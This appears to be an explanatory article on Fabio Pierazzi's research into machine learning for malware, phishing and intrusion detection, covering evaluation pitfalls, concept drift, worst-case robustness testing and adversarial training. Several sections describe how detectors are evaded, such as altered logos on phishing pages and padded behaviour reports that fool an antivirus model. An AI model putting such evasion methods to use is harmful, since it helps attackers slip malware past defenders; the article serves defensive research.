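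KITSUNE, a network intrusion detector, computes 115 features for each packet and passes them through 13 small neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows and raised an alarm when the count was unusually high or low. With both raising false alarms on 0.1% of harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets and KITSUNE caught 88.2%. The attack was too easy to detect in this recording, because harmless traffic seemed to stop as soon as the attack began. Arp and colleagues used the rule to show that a dataset on which counting packets works this well can't justify a complex detector.

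The remaining study examined programs that identify who wrote a piece of code. The programs had learned to recognise templates that contestants in a programming competition pasted into every entry, often without using them. When the team removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. After retraining on cleaned files, accuracy was only 6 to 7% below the original, so most of it did not depend on the unused code.

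The authors had themselves published in the four fields, and their case studies did not measure the effect of every pitfall. Arp and colleagues accept that researchers can't always avoid sampling bias or laboratory tests, and ask them to discuss such limits openly. In a 2023 article for the wider readership of *IEEE Security & Privacy* magazine, Cavallaro, Kinder, Pendlebury and Pierazzi asked whether machine learning models for malware detection were "ready for prime time".

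### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Pierazzi's problem-space attacks had assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Such an attacker can compute a gradient, which shows how much the classifier's score changes when each feature changes slightly. For the torch app, the gradient would show which change lowers the suspicion score fastest. An attacker without the gradient has to guess or try many versions of the app.

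In July 2022, at a seminar on the security of machine learning at Dagstuhl, a conference centre in Germany, several people from industry remarked that real attackers guess. A week later Giovanni Apruzzese, by then at the University of Liechtenstein, discussed this in a call with Pierazzi, according to the slides of Apruzzese's 2023 talk. They wrote a position paper with Hyrum Anderson of the security company Robust Intelligence, David Freeman of Meta, and Savino Dambra and Kevin Roundy of Norton. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on adversarial attacks has drifted away from what attackers do and what defenders need.

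Their first case study describes how Facebook filters spam. One layer of defence looks for automated activity, the next for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for abnormal behaviour. Only the last layer examines the content of a post, and the deep learning models that academics usually attack are mainly used there. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. Attacks that query a classifier repeatedly would also have to get past the first layer.

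The second study looked for adversarial attacks in the records of a commercial phishing detector, which visually compares web pages with those of well-known companies. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the authors went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The tricks were simple, and some are decades old. The company name appeared in a different style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 used cropping.

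Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how the attackers made these pages. Their sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page crafted well enough to get a confident "harmless" verdict. They had also searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are weak evidence too, since a victim who does not notice an attack cannot report it.

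The third study concerns the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but fooled seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had sent. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries and finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-placed team, one person, needed 608 but finished by day 12. Researchers often measure effort by the number of queries, and by that measure the slowest team used the least effort. Elapsed time is not a good measure either, because the winners deliberately waited to see what the others did.

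The study also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% ran experiments on real systems. More than a quarter did not mention costs.

### What the paper asks of researchers

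The paper argues that researchers should describe what an attacker knows and can do for every part of a system, including the steps before and after the classifier. It recommends dropping the terms "white box" and "black box", which papers use inconsistently, and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of each part.

They should also estimate costs for both attacker and defender, including human time. A defence is worth building if it costs much less than the damage it is likely to prevent, which depends on how likely the attack is. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest using the change history of an attack's code as a rough record of the work behind the attack.

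Another position is that companies could help academics by sharing diagrams of their systems or offering bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). The last is that researchers should publish their code, and that colleagues should treat any mistakes they find in it as something to learn from. Only about half of the 88 papers had released code, though the authors accept that there can be good reasons to hold some back.

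### The case for worst-case tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything that a less informed attacker with the same tools can do, so if no attack by the first can succeed, none by the second can either. A defender who tests only against tricks that criminals commonly use today, such as blurring logos, learns little about whether the defence will withstand future ones.

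Arp and colleagues, including Pierazzi, had similarly advised researchers to test against attackers with full knowledge where possible, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

This argument has two limits. First, the guarantee covers only the changes the test allows. Many image studies allow only tiny pixel changes, and a detector that withstands all of those may still fail when a phisher crops the logo. Second, a failed attack does not prove that no attack exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and got around seven of them. Those seven had made the gradient useless to standard attacks without removing the weakness. In this research, the gradient was useful for measuring robustness, whether or not any criminal had computed one.

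*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients. It models an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, in a search otherwise similar to the gradient-based one. On this view, gradients mainly make the search more efficient, and a patient attacker may be able to find the same weaknesses without them.

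Apruzzese and colleagues say that researchers can appropriately study the worst case, an attacker with perfect knowledge, and that companies with limited budgets can reasonably address common threats first. The disagreement is therefore mostly about priorities, and the paper is more persuasive as advice on spending than as a claim about what attackers will never do.

Later researchers have also examined how realistic the attacks studied in research are. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack with how organisations use AI. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector, and argues that most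 defences against such attacks are too burdensome for what they achieve. Evidence may stay scarce for some time, because an evasive file or web page seldom shows how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues call for better forensic methods for this reason, and they acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients.

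## Associate professor at University College London

Pierazzi's affiliations suggest that he moved from King's to University College London (UCL) in the second half of 2024. That July, the malware workshop he co-chaired, WoRMA (2024), still listed him at King's. The late-2024 competition entry on *TESSERACT* by McFadden and colleagues listed him at both universities, and by January 2025 he was advertising doctoral places at UCL, where Cavallaro had been since 2021. Pierazzi's Bluesky profile, *Fabio Pierazzi*, gives his title as associate professor in information security and his subject as "Trustworthy AI for Systems Security". His published views concern machine learning in security rather than wider questions of AI risk or regulation.

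Cavallaro's Systems Security Research Lab belongs to UCL's Information Security Research Group, according to his speaker biography, *Roundtable participant*. He and Pierazzi recruit together. A March 2025 advert was for a doctoral place researching threats to AI-enabled devices. In October 2025 Pierazzi advertised a four-year scholarship for someone with expertise in AI and cybersecurity to work with both of them.

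According to public pages, his doctoral students include Theo Chow and Shae McFadden, who both started at King's. Chow, who led the 2025 reassessment of *TESSERACT*, previously studied electronics at Warwick and microelectronics at Bristol, according to King's College London's *CYS Research Seminar* (2023). McFadden has a first degree in computer science from King's and studies deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose actions by rewarding good outcomes. McFadden's website also lists work with Cavallaro's lab and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

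### Tracing the causes of drift

Two adverts for doctoral projects give an idea of Pierazzi's plans at UCL. One is for UCL's *Drift Forensics of Machine Learning for Malware Classification*, in which the student would build tools to detect concept drift, find its causes and limit the damage. The project continues research that Chow began at King's. *TESSERACT* had measured how quickly detectors decline but had not identified the apps responsible. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) looked for those apps in Transcendent, the Android dataset for 2014 to 2018.

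They trained a linear classifier on the first six months of apps and tested it on each later month. For each test month they also built an "oracle", a second classifier trained on the same six months plus half of the apps from the test month. Both classifiers labelled the other half. If the oracle did much better, the month contained something the original classifier could not have learned from its training data. The team picked the three months in which the gap between the two F1 scores widened most, and counted how many samples of each malware family only the oracle had detected.

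Two families, Dnotua and Airpush, accounted for most of the gap. Dnotua did not occur in the first six months and became common only in the third year. When the team added early Dnotua samples to the training data, the classifier did much better, although its score still dropped in some months. Airpush was in the training data from the start, but it changed. A classifier trained on six months of Airpush and goodware caught only 51% of later Airpush samples. In the same experiment with a third family, Revmob, the classifier caught 100% of later samples. An oracle given only the new month's malware did almost as well as one also given that month's goodware, so changes in goodware mattered little.

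The oracle identified Dnotua mainly by two features that are not malicious in themselves. The web address of Google Tag Manager, an advertising and tracking tool, occurred in 89% of Dnotua samples but also in 39% of goodware. A function call that starts a background service occurred in 88% of Dnotua samples and 6% of goodware.

The method needs a correct family label for every malware sample, so it is more useful for explaining past failures than for catching new ones. The team also studied only the five largest of 177 families. They warned that bias in how researchers collect apps can look like drift.

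### Intrusion detection with language models

The second project, UCL's *Rethinking Intrusion Detection with Advanced AI for Explainable, Robust and Cost-Aware Decisions*, returns to the subject of Pierazzi's doctorate. Intrusion detectors raise more alerts than analysts can handle. Large language models could help interpret the data, but they are expensive to run, and it is hard to tell how they reach their conclusions.

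The student would work with network traffic, system logs and records of programs' calls to the operating system. The aims are to explain each alert, give a confidence level for it and find more efficient ways to use the models. The student might also test the methods with security professionals. Pierazzi's EPSRC award is also about explanations.

### Hardening a commercial antivirus model

Pierazzi was still at King's when he worked on *How to Train your Antivirus*, by Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024). The team included Cavallaro, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and one at the security company Gen Digital. They aimed to make a model used in a well-known commercial antivirus product harder to evade.

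The standard defence is adversarial training. A developer alters malware until it fools the classifier, adds the altered samples to the training data with the correct label, and retrains. Researchers usually use gradients to find the alterations, but Pierazzi's work on problem-space attacks had shown that the resulting feature values may not correspond to any working program. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that could make only realistic changes.

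The antivirus model judges a Windows program by what it does when it runs. The team ran 26,200 programs for 150 seconds each in isolated virtual machines. For each one, the model received a report that listed the files, system settings, commands and function calls the program had used. The training then went as follows:

1. The attacker starts with the report on a malicious program.
2. It adds or replaces an entry. It chooses which of the report's 13 sections to change and what to write there, for example a random string or a word common in reports on goodware. It can't delete entries or replace function calls, because either might break the malware.
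3. It continues until the model labels the report harmless or it reaches a limit of 1,000 changes. A second experiment allowed 2,000.
4. The team adds the altered reports to the training data, labelled as malware, and retrains the model.

After 15 rounds, the team trained a new attacker from scratch and tested it on held-out malware. This is a fairer test because the model has already learned to resist the old attacker. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

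| How the team trained the model | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Adversarial training with gradients | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial training with reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Before the hardening, ten changes were often enough to make the model misclassify a report, which had about 1,000 entries on average. Training with gradients hardly helped, probably because it prepared the model for reports that no real program would produce. The protection did not reduce accuracy on unaltered reports, which was about 99% for all three versions.

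The paper also includes a theorem about robustness. An attacker receives a reward of 1 for each program that evades the model and 0 for each that doesn't, so its average reward is the share of programs that evade. If the best possible attacker has an average reward of 1 − p, the model is robust with probability p. For example, an average of 0.016 gives p = 0.984. A trained attacker may not be the best possible one, so even a success rate of zero doesn't guarantee that the model is robust. The theorem also covers only the permitted changes, and an attacker who can rewrite the malware's source code has more options.

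The team altered the reports, not the programs. They estimated that running every altered program would have taken about seven years, whereas editing the reports took about 45 hours. They confirmed on a handful of programs that such changes were possible without breaking the malware. This shortcut favours defenders, since a real attacker has to produce a working program.

All the malware came from three families, which the team chose because they show their malicious behaviour without an internet connection. Two-thirds of the programs were malicious, and the benign ones covered a longer period. Under the rules of *TESSERACT*, the 99% accuracy is therefore not a reliable guide to performance in ordinary use, although the comparison between training methods is still informative.

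### Accept, flag or defer

McFadden and Pierazzi then applied reinforcement learning to detection itself. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to choose whether to accept an app as goodware, flag it as malware, or defer it to an analyst. In Transcendent, deferring doubtful apps was a separate step after classification.

The network treats each app as a separate decision and receives its reward immediately. Earlier researchers had treated a series of apps as a sequence of linked decisions, which can teach a network false connections between unrelated apps. In a comparison without the option to defer, treating apps separately gave a higher AUT, the average score over time, in 74 of 100 settings.

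For a verdict, the size of the reward is the product of two factors:

- **Class.** The factor is 10 for malware and 1 for goodware, because only about 10% of apps are malware.
- **Time.** The factor is half the number of months since the first training app, with a minimum of one half. Recent apps therefore count for more.

The reward is positive for a correct verdict and negative for a wrong one. For an app from month six, the time factor is 3. If the app is malware, the reward is 30 for flagging it and −30 for accepting it. If it is goodware, the reward is 3 for accepting it and −3 for flagging it.

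If the network's verdict would have been wrong, deferring earns a reward equal to a tenth of the penalty avoided. If the verdict would have been right, deferring brings a penalty of ten times the reward given up. For the malicious app from month six, deferring earns a reward of 3 if the network would have accepted the app and a penalty of 300 if it would have flagged it. The researchers can also add a fixed penalty for each deferral.

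A network that had learned to maximise these rewards perfectly would never defer. When a network is about to accept a malicious app, deferring earns 3, but flagging the app would earn 30. Because there are only two possible verdicts, switching to the other one always earns more than deferring. In practice the networks did defer, but the number of deferrals may depend heavily on how training went.

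The team tested DRMD on Transcendent and on the newer set of apps from 2021 to 2023, training on the first year of each and testing on the rest. They used DREBIN's features and a much smaller set of 379 features called Ramda. They compared DRMD with the best of three conventional classifiers, one of which had the same network design as DRMD. Without deferral or retraining, DRMD's AUT was higher by 5.18 ± 5.44 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain was 14.49 ± 12.86 points with deferral, and 10.06 ± 10.81 with both deferral and retraining.

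The spreads are about as large as the gains, and the individual results show why. The table gives AUTs on a scale of 0 to 1. In the deferral columns, the conventional classifier set aside as many apps as DRMD did, starting with its least certain predictions.

| Apps and features | Best conventional | DRMD | Best conventional, with deferral | DRMD, with deferral | Apps deferred per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
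| 2021–2023, DREBIN | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 53 |
| 2021–2023, Ramda | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 630 |
| 2014–2018, DREBIN | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 242 |
| 2014–2018, Ramda | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 592 |

The largest gain, 0.43, is for Ramda features on the newer apps. With deferral, DRMD's score there rose by only 0.10, while the conventional score fell from 0.34 to 0.11. Much of the gain therefore comes from the conventional approach's poor way of choosing which apps to defer, and a better method such as Transcendent's might have reduced the gain. With DREBIN's features, which gave higher scores throughout, the gains from deferral were 0.03 and 0.08.

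DRMD did worse than conventional classifiers in some settings, trailing by up to 0.11 on the 2014–2018 apps with DREBIN's features when analysts labelled 400 apps a month for retraining. The team trained DRMD once for each setting, so the spreads reflect differences between settings and do not show how much a result would vary across repeated training runs.

### Eleven pitfalls of reinforcement learning

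A year later, McFadden, Pierazzi and others, several of them from the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed how deep reinforcement learning is used across cybersecurity. Their paper, *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), follows the model of "Dos and Don'ts", the earlier catalogue of machine learning pitfalls.

Their searches in April and December 2025 found 1,603 distinct papers. They kept the 363 that had appeared in a highly ranked conference or journal, or that averaged more than ten citations a year. Of these, 66 applied deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem as their main contribution, including *How to Train your Antivirus*.

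Two reviewers independently judged whether each of 11 pitfalls was present, partly present or absent in each paper. They agreed on 81.5% of the judgements, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.712. They settled the rest by discussion and decided in the paper's favour when the evidence was unclear. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, including partial cases.

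The most common problem, in 71% of papers, was not showing that the agent (the program that learns to choose actions) had settled on a stable strategy before training ended. About two-thirds did not properly examine how much results varied between training runs. Chance strongly affects this kind of training, so a single run may be unusually good or bad. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, a standard that *DRMD* did not meet. Half of the papers did not fully show that their gains came from what the agent had learned rather than from useful information or powerful actions its designers had given it.

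Some pitfalls concern the way researchers describe a security task to the agent. To measure the effect, the team retrained Link, a tool that looks for cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker insert code into a web page. Link builds a test input step by step, but its description of the input sometimes merged different cases. One feature covered image, video and audio tags, so the description did not show which one the agent had used. The team separated these cases, which increased the features from 47 to 53.

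Over 20 training runs, the average share of flaws found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%. The 95% confidence intervals (59.4–90.9% for the original and 76.7–94.0% for the new version) overlap considerably, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The experiment also used a standard collection of deliberately vulnerable web applications with only 32 such flaws.

### The WoRMA workshop

In 2022 Pierazzi and Nedim Šrndić started WoRMA, an annual workshop on malware analysis. dblp's *Workshop on Robust Malware Analysis (WoRMA)* lists them as editors of the first proceedings. The first meeting took place alongside a security conference in Nagasaki, Japan. According to the call for papers on the website of WoRMA (2022), detectors are fragile because they rely on evidence that attackers can easily falsify. Such evidence includes the characteristic strings of code in traditional signatures and many of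 the features that classifiers use.

Since 2023 the workshop has been held alongside the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. For the second meeting, in Delft, Pierazzi and Šrndić invited researchers to rebuild important detectors whose code was not public, according to the call from WoRMA (2023). Authors had to supply working software and a short video tutorial. The organisers described this type of submission as experimental, and the next year's call did not include it.

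The workshop's name changed from "Robust Malware Analysis" to "Rethinking Malware Analysis" for the 2024 meeting in Vienna, and generative AI was added to the list of topics. Pierazzi's co-chairs that year were Savino Dambra of Gen Digital, who had worked with him on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, and Vera Rimmer of KU Leuven. In 2025 he chaired the Venice meeting with Rimmer and Simone Aonzo of EURECOM, a French research institute. The call from WoRMA (2025) added a topic on the gap between academic research and industry. The call from WoRMA (2026) scheduled the fifth meeting for 6 July 2026 in Lisbon.
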